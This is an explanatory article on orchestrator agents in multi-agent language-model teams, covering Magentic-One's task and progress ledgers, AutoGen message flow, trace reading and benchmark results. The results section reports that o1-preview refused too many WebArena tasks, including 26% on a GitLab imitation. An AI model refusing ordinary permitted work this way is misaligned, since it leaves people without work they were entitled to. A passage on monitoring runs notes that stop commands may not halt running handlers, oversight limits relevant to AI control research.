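# Orchestrators in teams of language-model agents, and why their long conversations are hard to follow

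## Agents, messages and the record of a run

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers build teams of several programs that share one task, each usually with its own model, instructions and tools. In many of these teams one member, the orchestrator, plans the task, chooses which member acts next, instructs it and decides when the work is done. The members that carry out its instructions are called workers, and each usually has one kind of tool, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The members coordinate by sending messages. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with five developers at Microsoft who build such teams, reports that a single task can take from 50 to more than 100 messages, most of them text-heavy. A person has to make sense of these messages to find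 out why a team gave a wrong answer, or to stop it before it does damage.

### A baseball question

One task that Epperson and colleagues studied asks how many at bats the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that season. A batter gets a walk, a free advance to first base, when the pitcher throws four balls outside the strike zone. An at bat is an officially counted turn at batting, and turns that end in a walk are not counted. A person could find a table of the team's 1977 batting figures, find the player with the most walks, and read his at bats from the same row. The answer is 519. The team of agents in the study consistently got it wrong, in one recorded run after 71 messages.

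The question comes from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, presented 466 questions that are conceptually simple but tedious to answer. Many require searching the web or reading a spreadsheet or image, and each has one short answer that a program can check. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the team that failed the baseball question, reported that the best entry on GAIA's public leaderboard scored 40.5% in October 2024. A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a system with 64.8%, though on the 165 questions with public answers rather than the hidden test set. The failures that researchers recorded in 2024 and early 2025 therefore come from an older generation of models.

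*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is a similar test limited to the open web. It has 214 tasks that take a person at least several minutes, such as finding the supermarkets near a Chicago park that sell a ready-to-eat salad for under 15 dollars. The answers are spread across more than 525 pages on 258 websites.

GAIA and AssistantBench score wrong answers differently, so whether a run counts as a failure depends partly on which rule is used. GAIA requires an exact match, apart from small differences in format. AssistantBench gives partial credit. For a number, its score is max{0, 1 − log₁₀(*larger*/*smaller*)}, where *larger* and *smaller* are the larger and smaller of the correct number and the system's answer. If a team gave 600 for the baseball question, it would score 0 under GAIA's rule and about 0.94 under AssistantBench's.

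### From a model to an agent

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and keeps state over several turns. Suppose that a single agent gets the baseball question. Its program first sends the model a text containing the developer's description of the agent's job, a list of the tools the agent may use, and the question. The model may output an answer immediately, but it is more likely to output a request, in a fixed format, for a web search on the 1977 Yankees. The model cannot run the search itself, so the program runs it, adds the request and the results to the text, and calls the model again. This time the output may be a request to open one of the pages. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead of a request, or when the program reaches a limit. Yoran and colleagues, for instance, stopped their web agents after 30 rounds.

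State is whatever carries over from one call to the next. Much of it is text, the growing history of requests and results, but some is held elsewhere. For example, an agent's browser has a page open at a particular scroll position. If a batting table is further down the page, the agent won't see it on the screen, whatever the history contains.

A model's context is the text, and for many models now also the images, that it receives when it produces its next output. The AI company Anthropic includes instructions, tools, outside data and the message history in this. Models read text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens that one call can use. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, points out that the window has to hold both input and output, and that an agent that makes hundreds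 of tool calls in one turn could use it up. This can happen because each new prompt repeats what came before. When a user adds a message, OpenAI explains, the prompt for the new turn includes the messages and tool calls of the previous turns.

The limit is easy to put in symbols. Let *W* be the size of the window, *s* the length of the opening text, *r* the number of tokens that each round of request and result adds, and *o* the room that the next output needs. The *n*th call fits only if

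*s* + (*n* − 1)*r* + *o* ≤ *W*.

For example, if a model's context window holds 100,000 tokens, the opening text takes 5,000, each round adds 2,500 and the output needs 5,000, then the 37th call is the last that fits. Before the next call, the program has to drop or shorten old entries, and from then on the model works without the lost details. In a team, each agent that has a model also has its own context, so one agent may lack a detail that another still has.

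### How messages travel in AutoGen

Magentic-One runs on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building teams of agents. An agent in AutoGen is a piece of Python code. The term is slightly broader here than in the definition above because it also covers a component that only executes code and never calls a model. These agents can communicate only through messages, according to Microsoft's *Message and Communication*.

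Each message is a piece of data with a type. A text message might hold some content and the name of its source, and an image message might hold the address of a picture and the source. The developer writes a handler for every type of message that an agent should deal with. The handler is a function that runs when a message of that type arrives. It may call a model, use a tool, change the agent's state (for example, by opening a new web page), and send a message of its own.

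In the design Epperson and colleagues describe, agents send all their messages through a central program, the runtime, which queues them and delivers them one by one. This makes it convenient to keep a record, because all the traffic can be observed in one place. Microsoft's *Agent and Agent Runtime* lists support for monitoring and debugging among the runtime's functions.

An agent can address one other agent or many. A direct message works much like a function call: the sender names the recipient and can wait for the reply, and if the recipient's code crashes, the sender receives the error. A broadcast goes to every agent subscribed to a topic, except the sender. If a recipient's handler returns a reply, the runtime discards it, and if the handler crashes, the runtime logs the error without passing it to the sender. Other agents can still publish their own messages afterwards, but an agent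 that broadcasts an instruction and receives no messages cannot tell whether the others are working or have failed.

Agents also produce text that they don't send to anyone else on the team. Epperson and colleagues call these entries "thoughts" and describe them as log messages that help with debugging. In one of their examples, the Orchestrator asks the Web Surfer, the worker with the browser, to sort a table on the current page. The Web Surfer logs a thought about which low-level action would do this, then queues a message for delivery reporting that it clicked a certain part of the page.

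AgentChat, a simpler layer on top of AutoGen's core, has separate types for chat messages and events. In Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.messages*, chat messages are those that agents send to one another, while events show users and applications what an agent is doing. Events include requests to run a tool, the results of those requests and the choice of the next speaker. They also include thoughts, which can contain the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer or the extra text that accompanies a tool call.

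Microsoft is replacing AutoGen with Microsoft Agent Framework, and released version 1.0 of the new framework on 3 April (Microsoft, 2026). VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes Microsoft as promising fixes for AutoGen but no new features. AutoGen still matters here because the studies of Magentic-One used it.

### Traces and steps

A trace is the stored record of a run's messages, tool calls, results and sometimes internal reasoning. According to Fourney and colleagues, a system should give its user both an answer and a trace of the observations and steps that led to it. In AgentChat, each entry can include an identifier, the name of the agent that produced it, the time and the number of tokens used. The basic message class has no field for the recipient, so a log needs another source for it, such as the runtime.

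A step is one recorded entry in a trace, but studies divide runs into entries in different ways. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single definition, and they count the steps their human annotators took. By that count, a question on GAIA's easiest level, which includes the baseball question, generally needs no more than five. For the web agents of Yoran and colleagues, a step is one look at a screenshot followed by one action on the page. If every message counts as a step, an easy question can take 71. A claim that a run went wrong "at step 30" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the steps were counted.

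### What agents sent, what they saw and what the program stored

The messages agents sent, the contexts their models worked from and the entries the program saved in the trace overlap a great deal, but they are not the same. An agent may not have seen everything in the trace.

A message can be sent without ever reaching a model. In an example from Microsoft, a test agent accepts pictures only from senders whose names begin with "user2". When "user1" sends a picture, no handler matches it and nothing happens. A message can also reach a model and later disappear from its context. In Magentic-One, all agents clear their contexts each time the Orchestrator revises the plan. The old messages stay in the log for readers, but the agents lose their content unless the new plan repeats it.

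A model's context holds material that no teammate sent. For example, the Web Surfer uses its own instructions and a screenshot of the page to choose where to click. A message that reaches both the model and the human reader can also take a different form for each. AutoGen's message classes have one method that produces text-only output for the console and others that prepare content for the model. A screenshot that the model received as an image can therefore appear in the console log only as words or a placeholder.

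The decision about what to store is separate from the decision about what to send. The log includes thoughts that nobody sent, while some other output is only shown on screen. GitHub's *Streaming events*, which documents a software kit for developers, distinguishes events that the program saves to disk from fragments and progress updates that it only shows live. Some of what shaped a run may not be in any message or log. Epperson and colleagues note that a browser's state includes any scripts running on the open page, which their tool did not try to save.

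Suppose a log of the baseball run contains the correct row of the batting table in one entry and a wrong final answer fifty entries later. The Orchestrator may have had the row in its context and misread it, lost the row when the plan changed, or never received it because the entry was one of the Web Surfer's thoughts. Each of these failures needs a different fix. A reader can tell from the log alone which one occurred only if the log records what was in the Orchestrator's context when it gave the answer, or lets the reader work that out.

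### Reading afterwards and reading during the run

People read traces for two purposes, and the purposes make different demands.

Debugging begins when the run is over. The aim is to find the mistake and change the agents' instructions or tools so that later runs succeed. The developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed print all the messages to the console, save the output as one text file and read through it. In the experiment that followed, participants received the task, the correct answer and the team's wrong answer, so they already knew that something had gone wrong. They also had the whole trace and could go back and forth in it.

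A monitor is a person or program that reads a run while it is under way and can raise an alarm or stop it. It has only the entries so far and, on a real task, no answer key. If the Web Surfer reports the wrong player's figures at message 20, the team may or may not notice and correct itself by message 25. A monitor that interrupts too readily will spoil runs that would have recovered, but if it waits for certainty, it may act too late. The same developers also asked for a way to interrupt agents that seemed stuck or were heading down the wrong path.

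Catching an error late wastes some time and money when the error is in a baseball statistic. The harm is greater when agents can change things. Fourney and colleagues mention that an agent might delete files, which careful reading the next morning will not prevent. A stop command also does not always take effect at once. Microsoft notes that in the AutoGen runtime meant for local development, the command immediately halts processing of the queue but does not cancel a handler that is already running. If a worker has begun to execute a script when the command is given, the script may still finish.

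## How an orchestrator plans, delegates and re-plans

An orchestrator plans the work, assigns it, tracks it and stops it. It assigns work through handoffs, which are messages in which one agent tells another to do part of the task. In one handoff, for example, the Orchestrator asks the Web Surfer to sort a table.

In Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released in November 2024, a program calls a language model at fixed points to do all four jobs. Fourney and colleagues describe the program in enough detail to follow each step. They ran one version with GPT-4o in every agent that has a model. In a second version, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did the planning and wrote the code, while GPT-4o did the rest.

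### The four workers

For each request, the Web Surfer chooses one browser action, such as visiting an address, clicking, typing or scrolling, and reports back with a screenshot and a written description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to technical support by telephone, because the Orchestrator knows what should happen but has to rely on the Web Surfer to do it and describe the result. The Web Surfer can also answer a question about a whole page in response to a single request, so the Orchestrator doesn't have to request each scroll separately.

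The File Surfer does the same for files on the computer, but it can only read them. It converts documents to Markdown, a plain-text format, so it cannot answer questions about a document's figures or layout. The Coder writes programs and analyses what the other agents have found. It writes a new, self-contained program for every request, and sometimes fails because the new program relies on functions from an earlier one that are no longer available. The Computer Terminal, which has no language model, runs the programs.

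The baseball question needs little more than the Web Surfer, but another GAIA task, which Fourney and colleagues use to introduce the system, needs the whole team. The user supplies an image of a Python script and asks for a number that depends on the script's output. The File Surfer extracts the code from the image, the Coder analyses it, and the Computer Terminal runs it and gets a web address. The Web Surfer opens the address and finds a second program, written in C++. The Coder and the Computer Terminal handle that program too, and the Orchestrator then reports the result.

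This division of labour lets the Orchestrator choose among four workers instead of dozens of clicks, commands and file operations. Each worker then chooses from its own short list of actions. But the Orchestrator has only the worker's report to plan from. If the Web Surfer's screenshot shows only the top half of a table and its description leaves out the rest, the Orchestrator plans its next step without the bottom half.

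### The task ledger and the plan

A ledger is a structured record of facts, plan or progress that the orchestrator keeps and updates. Magentic-One has two. The task ledger holds the known facts about the task and the team's plan, and the progress ledger holds the Orchestrator's assessment of the work at each turn.

Before any worker acts, the Orchestrator fills in the task ledger with four kinds of entry. For the baseball question they might look like this (the entries are invented for illustration and do not come from the recorded run):

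- **Given or verified facts:** the team is the New York Yankees, and the season is the 1977 regular season.
- **Facts to look up:** the walks and at bats of each player on the team.
- **Facts to derive:** which player had the most walks.
- **Educated guesses:** the player was probably in the line-up most days, so he probably had more than 400 at bats.

The guesses are for information that the model may recall from training but cannot confirm. Fourney and colleagues wanted the team to benefit from this information without treating it as established. For example, an agent might fall back on a guess only when it is stuck or out of time.

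The Orchestrator then uses the ledger and a description of each worker to write a plan, which lists steps in ordinary language and names a worker for each. For the baseball question, the plan might have the Web Surfer find a table of batting figures, identify the player with the most walks, and read off his at bats. Neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow the plan. Fourney and colleagues liken its role to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A person comparing the plan with the trace should therefore expect skipped and reordered steps, which are not necessarily mistakes.

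The whole outer loop, in simplified form, is:

```
OUTER LOOP
write the task ledger: given facts, facts to look up,
                       facts to derive, educated guesses
write a plan from the ledger and the workers' descriptions
repeat:
    clear all agents' contexts and reset their states
    outcome = INNER LOOP
    if outcome is "complete" or "limit reached":
        leave the loop
    reflect: what went wrong, what is new, what to do differently
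    update the task ledger and revise the plan
read the transcript and the ledger
give the final answer, or the best guess
```

The agents lose their old messages whenever the plan changes, so an error in the task ledger can remain after the evidence against it is gone. For example, if the Orchestrator has recorded the wrong player under "verified facts", the new attempt starts with that entry, but the web page that would have exposed the error is no longer in any agent's context.

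When the team reaches a limit on time or attempts, the Orchestrator still gives an answer if it has a guess. A wrong number at the end of a trace may therefore come from a misread table, or it may be a guess the Orchestrator made because the team had reached a limit.

### The progress ledger and the stall counter

Inside the outer loop, the Orchestrator and the workers take turns. At the start of each turn the Orchestrator's model receives the task ledger and the current conversation, and answers five questions:

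1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team looping or repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The answers make up the progress ledger. The program uses them as follows:

```
INNER LOOP
stalls = 0
repeat:
    answer the five questions
    if the request is satisfied: return "complete"
    if a limit on time or attempts is reached: return "limit reached"
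    if the team is looping or not making progress:
        stalls = stalls + 1
    if stalls > 2: return "stalled"
    send the instruction to the chosen worker
    add the worker's report to the conversation
```

The stall counter gives the team a chance to recover from small errors. Fourney and colleagues set the threshold to 2 in their experiments, so after the first and second stalls the Orchestrator still chooses a worker and sends an instruction. The third stall returns the program to the outer loop, where the Orchestrator reflects on what went wrong and writes a new plan. The counter must then restart from zero, or the next stall would end the new attempt too.

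In their account of the loop, Fourney and colleagues give a rule for raising the counter but none for lowering it within an attempt. If the counter never falls, three isolated turns without progress in a run of forty are enough to make the orchestrator discard a plan that is working. If the counter returns to zero after every turn with progress, a team can keep alternating between one useful turn and two wasted ones until it reaches another limit.

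An ordinary program has to act on the five answers, so they must arrive in a fixed format. An orchestrator can therefore fail even if it makes no mistake about the task itself. In AutoGen's version, the program raises an error if the progress ledger lacks a required field or names an agent that isn't on the team, according to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat … magentic_one_group_chat*. *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を頑張って動かしてみた*, a developer's article on the Japanese website Zenn, describes running a later Microsoft version with gpt-oss:20b, a small open-weight model. The model produced a plan, but an error stopped the run before it reached a result. The developer suspected that the model's control data was not reliably in the right format.

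### One turn on the baseball question

Suppose the Web Surfer has just opened a page of 1977 Yankees statistics and reported that the top of a batting table is visible. The Orchestrator now fills in the progress ledger. The entries here are again invented.

| Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Is the request fully satisfied? | No. The team has not identified the player with the most walks. |
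| Is the team repeating itself? | No. This is the first page of statistics it has opened. |
| Is it making progress? | Yes. The page has a table with walks and at bats. |
| Which agent should act next? | The Web Surfer. |
| What instruction should it receive? | Sort the batting table by walks and report the top row, including at bats. |

The stall counter stays at 0 and the program sends the instruction. The Web Surfer's model receives it with a marked-up screenshot of the page and clicks the heading of the walks column. It then reports what the page now looks like.

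If the click has no effect and the Orchestrator repeats the instruction, it should soon detect the lack of progress. When the counter reaches 3 after successive turns without progress, the Orchestrator makes a new plan, which might send the Web Surfer to a page that directly lists the team's leader in walks.

Suppose instead that the first click sorts the column in ascending order. The top row then belongs to a player with hardly any walks, and the Web Surfer reports his at bats accurately. Because the Orchestrator requested the top row and received it, it may well record the request as satisfied. The team would then return a wrong answer with the stall counter still at 0. The number of walks in that row would reveal the mistake, but only if the model checks it. The Orchestrator can ask a worker for a second source before it stops, but none of the five questions requires this, so the procedure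 handles a stuck team better than one that is moving steadily towards a wrong answer.

### What the 2024 experiments measured

Fourney and colleagues ran their experiments between August and October 2024. The version with o1-preview answered 38% of the questions in GAIA's test set correctly and the version with only GPT-4o answered 32%, compared with 92% for people. On AssistantBench, the o1-preview version scored 27.7% with partial credit and 13.3% counting only exact answers. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on imitation websites such as a shop and a forum, the GPT-4o version completed 32.8% and people completed 78.2%. They did not report a WebArena score for the o1-preview version because o1-preview refused too many tasks, including 26% of those on an imitation of the software site GitLab.

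Fourney and colleagues suggest that the fixed overhead of planning and tracking helps on long tasks and creates extra opportunities for error on short ones. Their AssistantBench results fit this, since the GPT-4o version of Magentic-One did worse than the best competing system on the easy tasks (69.9% against 81%) and better on the hard ones (16.9% against 13.3%). On GAIA, however, the o1-preview version was slightly ahead of the best competitor on the easiest level (54.8% against 53.8%) and about four percentage points behind on each of the two harder levels. The competing systems differ from Magentic-One in many ways besides overhead, so neither pattern is strong evidence about the Orchestrator.

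A more direct test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. Fourney and colleagues ran ablations on the GPT-4o version using GAIA's validation set, the 165 questions with public answers. They first replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler mechanism from AutoGen that only selects the next speaker, and performance fell by 31%. Then they restored the Orchestrator and removed workers. Removing the Coder and the component that executes its code caused the smallest fall, 21%, and removing the File Surfer caused the largest, 39%.

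These are almost certainly relative falls. The same version solved only about a third of the test questions, so its score could hardly have fallen by 39 percentage points. For example, if the full team had answered 60 questions correctly, a 31% fall would leave it with about 41. The exact sizes are also uncertain, because with 165 questions, a score of one third has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

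Removing a worker lowers the team's performance only where the other agents can't make up for its absence, so the drop understates how much the worker does. In one run without the Coder and the Computer Terminal, the File Surfer read a program and worked out what it would print. In another run, without the File Surfer, the team looked for an online PDF viewer.

Fourney and colleagues conclude from the 31% fall that the ledgers are important, but the simple selector also makes no plan, does not track progress, cannot detect loops, and gives the workers no explicit instructions. Any of these differences could account for much of the fall. For example, a Web Surfer that is given a turn but no instruction must work out from the conversation what to do, and might go wrong for that reason alone. One could separate these effects by testing a selector that writes an instruction for each worker but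 keeps no ledger, and then adding the other parts one at a time. The published ablations include no such intermediate version. They support the claim that this Orchestrator did much better than a bare selector with the same workers, but they cannot show how much of the difference came from the ledgers.

### GAIA since 2024

GAIA scores have more than doubled since then. An entry dated 3 June 2026 on GAIA's official leaderboard scored 93.36% on the test set, slightly above the 92% that people scored in the original study. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), published by the company behind the entry, reports 281 correct answers out of 301 and claims first place. GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative".

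Princeton University's own tests give a lower figure, with a best accuracy of 79.2% (*Benchmark: GAIA*). Princeton uses the 165 validation questions (*GAIA Benchmark*) and tests different systems, so both figures may be correct.

The rise from 38% to 93% can't be credited to orchestration alone, because the models, the tools and the way of combining them all changed together. That makes it hard to tell how much a ledger or a planning loop contributed. It is also hard to credit a score to any one model, since the top entries listed by April 2026 on Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, combined models from several developers. Nvidia's ToolOrchestra scored 90.37% using a model with 8 billion parameters to pass tasks to tools and to much larger models, which shows that the orchestrator need not contain the largest model on the team.

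GAIA scores are now so high that they no longer distinguish the best systems very well. Its successor, Gaia2 (Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*), tests agents under time limits and in environments that change while they work.

### Later versions from Microsoft

Microsoft has carried the design into its newer software under the name Magentic orchestration. An early documentation page, *Magentic Orchestration*, labelled the feature experimental. On 8 July 2026, Microsoft announced in *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) that it was stable in Python and .NET, Microsoft's programming platform.

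The Orchestrator is now called the manager, and by default it uses the prompts from the 2024 paper. Developers supply their own workers instead of using the original four. In Microsoft's example, the manager has a coder and a researcher whose instructions rule out quantitative analysis. The task is to compare the energy use of three machine-learning models, so the manager would have the researcher look up the figures and the coder do the calculations. Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well the method performs outside the original design, so the 2024 ablation results may not apply to teams built with the new framework.

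Developers also get more control over when a run ends. The AutoGen version had default limits of 20 turns and three stalls. The stall limit matches the paper's rule if the program re-plans on reaching the third stall. In the new framework, developers can limit the number of rounds, the number of stalls and how often the manager may start again with a new plan. Microsoft's example sets these limits to 10, 3 and 2.

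People can take part in the planning. If the developer switches on plan review, the program shows the user the plan before the workers start, and the user either approves it or sends comments for a revision. The user can also review the new plan when the manager re-plans after a stall, with the current progress ledger shown next to it. These are good points for a check because a person can read a plan and the ledger's five answers much faster than the conversation behind them. But the user sees only the manager's account of the work. In the example with the wrongly sorted table, the progress ledger would show no problem, and since the team never stalled, the program would not prompt the user for a second review.

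### ProgRouter

*PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) builds on the idea of a ledger to save money and energy. It splits the assignment of work into two decisions. A coordinator, which keeps ledgers much like Magentic-One's, chooses which kind of worker should act next. A separate program, the router, then chooses which language model should play that worker. The models range from small and cheap to large and expensive.

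For this the router needs an estimate of how far the team has got. Magentic-One asks a model whether the team is making progress and gets a yes or a no. ProgRouter calculates a score *g* between 0 and 1:

*g* = *b* + *αr* + *βd* + *γe*.

The base value *b* depends on whether the work so far counts as invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete. The other terms adjust it, where *r* is the share of the task's requirements that the team has met, *d* is the recent trend, and *e* measures how meaningful the latest change was. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* also depend on the work's category. Fixed rules determine much of this from things the program can observe, such as whether code passes its tests.

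For each available model *m*, a predictor then estimates *y*(*m*), the amount by which *g* would rise if that model took the next step. The router values this at *V*(1 − *g*)*y*(*m*), where *V* sets how much quality matters relative to time and energy. It subtracts penalties for time and energy, which grow as the task uses up its budget, and a further penalty if earlier tasks have gone over budget. It then picks the model with the highest total. The factor 1 − *g* makes the same predicted gain count for more when the team is far from finished. A gain of 0.1 adds 0.08*V* when *g* is 0.2, but only 0.01*V* when *g* is 0.9, so a model that uses more time and energy is easier to justify early on or when the team is in trouble.

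Li and colleagues tested ProgRouter on two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval Plus and MBPP), on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and on questions that call for a long answer with sources (ASQA). They measured the graphics processor's energy use in joules. The table compares ProgRouter with whichever single model scored highest when it filled every worker role.

| Tasks | ProgRouter | Best single model throughout |
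|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus | 93.0%, 4,796 J | 97.1%, 5,443 J |
| MBPP | 79.4%, 3,376 J | 93.9%, 4,804 J |
| MATH-500 | 84.3%, 6,112 J | 92.2%, 26,276 J |
| ASQA | 92.1%, 18,373 J | 92.3%, 21,887 J |

Li and colleagues emphasise that ProgRouter stayed within the energy budget they had set for each benchmark, while the large models did not. Whether the energy saving justifies the lower score depends on the task. On the mathematics problems, ProgRouter used less than a quarter of the energy and scored about eight percentage points lower. On MBPP, it used about 30% less energy and scored more than fourteen points lower, which many users would consider a poor trade-off.

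The results also show how much a coordinator can get out of weak workers. On HumanEval Plus, 84.3% of the calls went to a model with half a billion parameters. When that model played every worker, the team solved only 19.1% of the tasks and still used a lot of energy (5,952 joules), because it needed so many more steps to recover from the model's failures.

ProgRouter doesn't answer the question about Magentic-One's ledgers, because Li and colleagues did not remove the coordinator's ledger in any of their ablations. Removing the predictor lowered the HumanEval Plus score from 93.0% to 89.0%, and replacing the progress score with one that used only test results lowered it from 93.0% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues also did not try the system on open-ended web navigation, where a team has no unit tests to check whether it has found the right row of a table.

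## Orchestration compared with other ways to divide the work

Magentic-One did much worse when its developers replaced the Orchestrator with a simple selector. They could also have fixed the order of work in advance, let the agents debate what to do, or given all the tools to one agent. These arrangements differ in who decides what happens next and what each agent sees.

### Four arrangements

In a fixed workflow, the developer chooses the order in which agents run ahead of time. For the baseball question, a program might always call a search agent, then an agent that reads tables, then one that writes the answer. Each agent typically sees the task and the earlier agents' output. The record follows that order, so a reader can go straight to the table-reading agent's entry.

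In a conversation among equals, no agent has authority over the others. Several agents might each propose a player, criticise the other proposals and vote, with everyone reading the same messages. Someone reading the transcript can easily find the arguments but may have trouble finding where the group made its decision.

A single agent with many tools makes every decision itself and sees every result, at least until its context window is full. Its record is one sequence of requests and results, which closely matches what the model had in its context.

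In orchestration, the orchestrator decides how to divide the work during the run. Each worker's context may hold the whole conversation or only that worker's part. The record has a main thread of handoffs and reports, with a branch for each worker, and a reader often has to go back and forth between the main thread and the branches.

A developer can change which agent makes the decisions without changing what information each agent sees. For example, an orchestrator can write its instructions into a transcript that every worker reads, or it can send each worker a private message. Experiments often change both at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, take up a warning from Ao and colleagues that if a team has more tools, more retrieved material or longer transcripts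 than its rival, nobody can tell whether it won through better coordination or more information.

### Borderline cases

Many orchestrators call their workers as tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that uses a tool to create subagents, much as it might use one to search the web. Both calls send text and get text back. The lead agent is an orchestrator because, unlike a search engine that just returns a list of pages, each subagent runs its own loop in its own context, choosing queries and deciding when it has found enough.

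Yan (2026) thinks, in *Multi-Agents*, that subagents which only look things up mostly resemble tool calls. Yan works at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The comparison is fair in that these subagents interact little with the rest of the system. But the difference matters to someone checking a wrong answer, because the mistake may be in the subagent's own trace.

ODSA, which Meng and Zhang (2026) built for hard exam questions and programming problems, is a borderline case. Each worker is a single call to a model, with no tools or memory, so it is not an agent by the definition used so far. ODSA still makes decisions by orchestration, since one model, the orchestrator, reads the results and chooses every next step.

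An orchestrator may also write its plan as a program. For the baseball question, the model could write code that gets the batting table from the Web Surfer, sorts it by walks and prints the top player's at bats. The code then controls what happens next while it runs. It may contain branches, such as trying a second website if the first has no table, but the model chose them before seeing any results. Such a run follows a fixed workflow that the model wrote. If the model then reads the output and writes a new program, it is orchestrating again, but it makes decisions only when it reads the output.

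### Shared transcripts and separate contexts

Suppose the Web Surfer opens six pages and finds the batting table on the last one. If all agents share one transcript, the Coder can check the figures against that page, but its context also includes the five useless pages. If the Web Surfer works in a separate context and returns one row, the Coder has much less to read but can't tell if it's the wrong row.

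Meng and Zhang keep contexts very small in ODSA. The orchestrator can have a worker write a new solution using a given approach, have a worker compare earlier solutions and write a better one, or propose a solution as final, but it never tries to solve the problem itself. A worker that writes a new solution receives only the problem and the orchestrator's instruction. On exam questions, a further model call condenses each worker's reasoning into a list of steps, normally under 700 words, and the orchestrator receives only that list and the answer. The model that checks a proposed final answer isn't given the steps.

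Meng and Zhang tested this on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions. Compared with a single call to the same model, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 60.7% with Gemma 4 31B, from 45.3% to 50.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 62.0% to 75.3% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across these questions and a set of programming problems, ODSA cost 9 to 22 times as much as a single call. A fairer comparison is with a fixed procedure that costs about the same, in which the model answers several times and a final call writes a new answer from those attempts. Over both sets, ODSA gained 9.0 points on average and the fixed procedure gained 7.4, so most of the benefit did not require an orchestrator.

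The orchestrator's instructions also had no consistent effect. When Meng and Zhang let workers attempt the problem without a suggested approach, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with GPT-OSS, fell by 3.3 with DeepSeek and stayed the same with Gemma.

*MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes a team that mixes shared and separate contexts. The team runs MadGraph, a program that physicists use to simulate particle collisions. The Orchestrator, a Planner and a Reviewer share one conversation. Each worker sees only the Orchestrator's instructions to it and its own reasoning, tool calls and replies. Unlike ODSA's workers, these workers keep all this between instructions, so one that has drawn a figure can adjust it later without starting again.

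Plehn and colleagues considered adding an agent's private reasoning to the shared conversation whenever that agent took its turn, but found that this confused the Orchestrator, which kept calling the same agent with almost identical instructions. They don't say how often this happened, so it is a developer's observation and not a measured effect. The reasoning was apparently the Orchestrator's own from earlier turns, not a worker's. They left it out, so the shared conversation contains the Orchestrator's brief stated reason for each call but not the longer reasoning behind it. Without that reasoning, the Orchestrator lost track of the next few steps it had planned, so they gave it a field for short notes to itself.

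### A travel agency with and without an orchestrator

*Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) compared a fixed order with an orchestrator on TravelPlanner, a test in which a system plans a trip of three, five or seven days. A plan passes only if it meets all the user's requirements, such as a budget, and all common-sense requirements.

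The team has experts on transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. All agents see the request and the public conversation. Only the expert that ran a search sees the raw results directly, but the program copies them into a notebook that the agent writing the final plan can read. In the fixed workflow, each expert speaks once, always in the same order. In the other version, an orchestrator reads the conversation, reflects on it and chooses who speaks next.

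The table gives the share of tasks with a passing plan, then the share in which the system delivered any plan before running out of steps.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.25% (91.25%) | 7.5% (91.25%) |
| Fixed order, no notebook | 1.25% (97.5%) | – |
| Fixed order with notebook | 5% (96.25%) | 15% (96.25%) |
| Orchestrator with notebook | 6.25% (83.75%) | 25% (87.5%) |

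These percentages are all consistent with a test of 80 tasks. If that was the number, adding the orchestrator raised the count of passing plans from four to five with GPT-4o and from 12 to 20 with Claude Sonnet 4. Only the second difference is large enough to take seriously. With GPT-4o, the notebook made more difference than the orchestrator. A team whose agents worked in a fixed order without a notebook did no better than one agent, because the agents kept inventing or misremembering the names of hotels and flights.

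The orchestrator's advantage was that it could return to an expert it had already consulted. Ou and colleagues give the example of a trip on which the only restaurant with vegetarian food takes the total over budget, so the team has to find a cheaper flight. A fixed order doesn't allow this. The orchestrator returned to the transport expert 0.66 times per task on average and to the hotel expert 0.63 times, but almost never to the experts on attractions (0.08) and restaurants (0.03). The share of hotel requirements that the plans failed to meet fell from 24.5% to 11.0%, and the share of transport requirements fell from 18.2% to 13.2%, but the share of restaurant requirements rose from 3.9% to 6.3%. The ability to return to experts also let conversations continue until the program cut them off, which is why the orchestrated teams delivered fewer plans.

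This orchestrator does less than Magentic-One's. It picks the next speaker but writes no instruction and adds nothing to the conversation. A reader of the public transcript can therefore see that the hotel expert spoke twice, but not why. The fixed workflow neither chose the order of speakers nor included the reflection, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

### Anthropic and Cognition

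In June 2025, two companies published conflicting advice within a day of each other. Anthropic recommended an orchestrator with subagents for research, while *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) recommended a single agent for most purposes.

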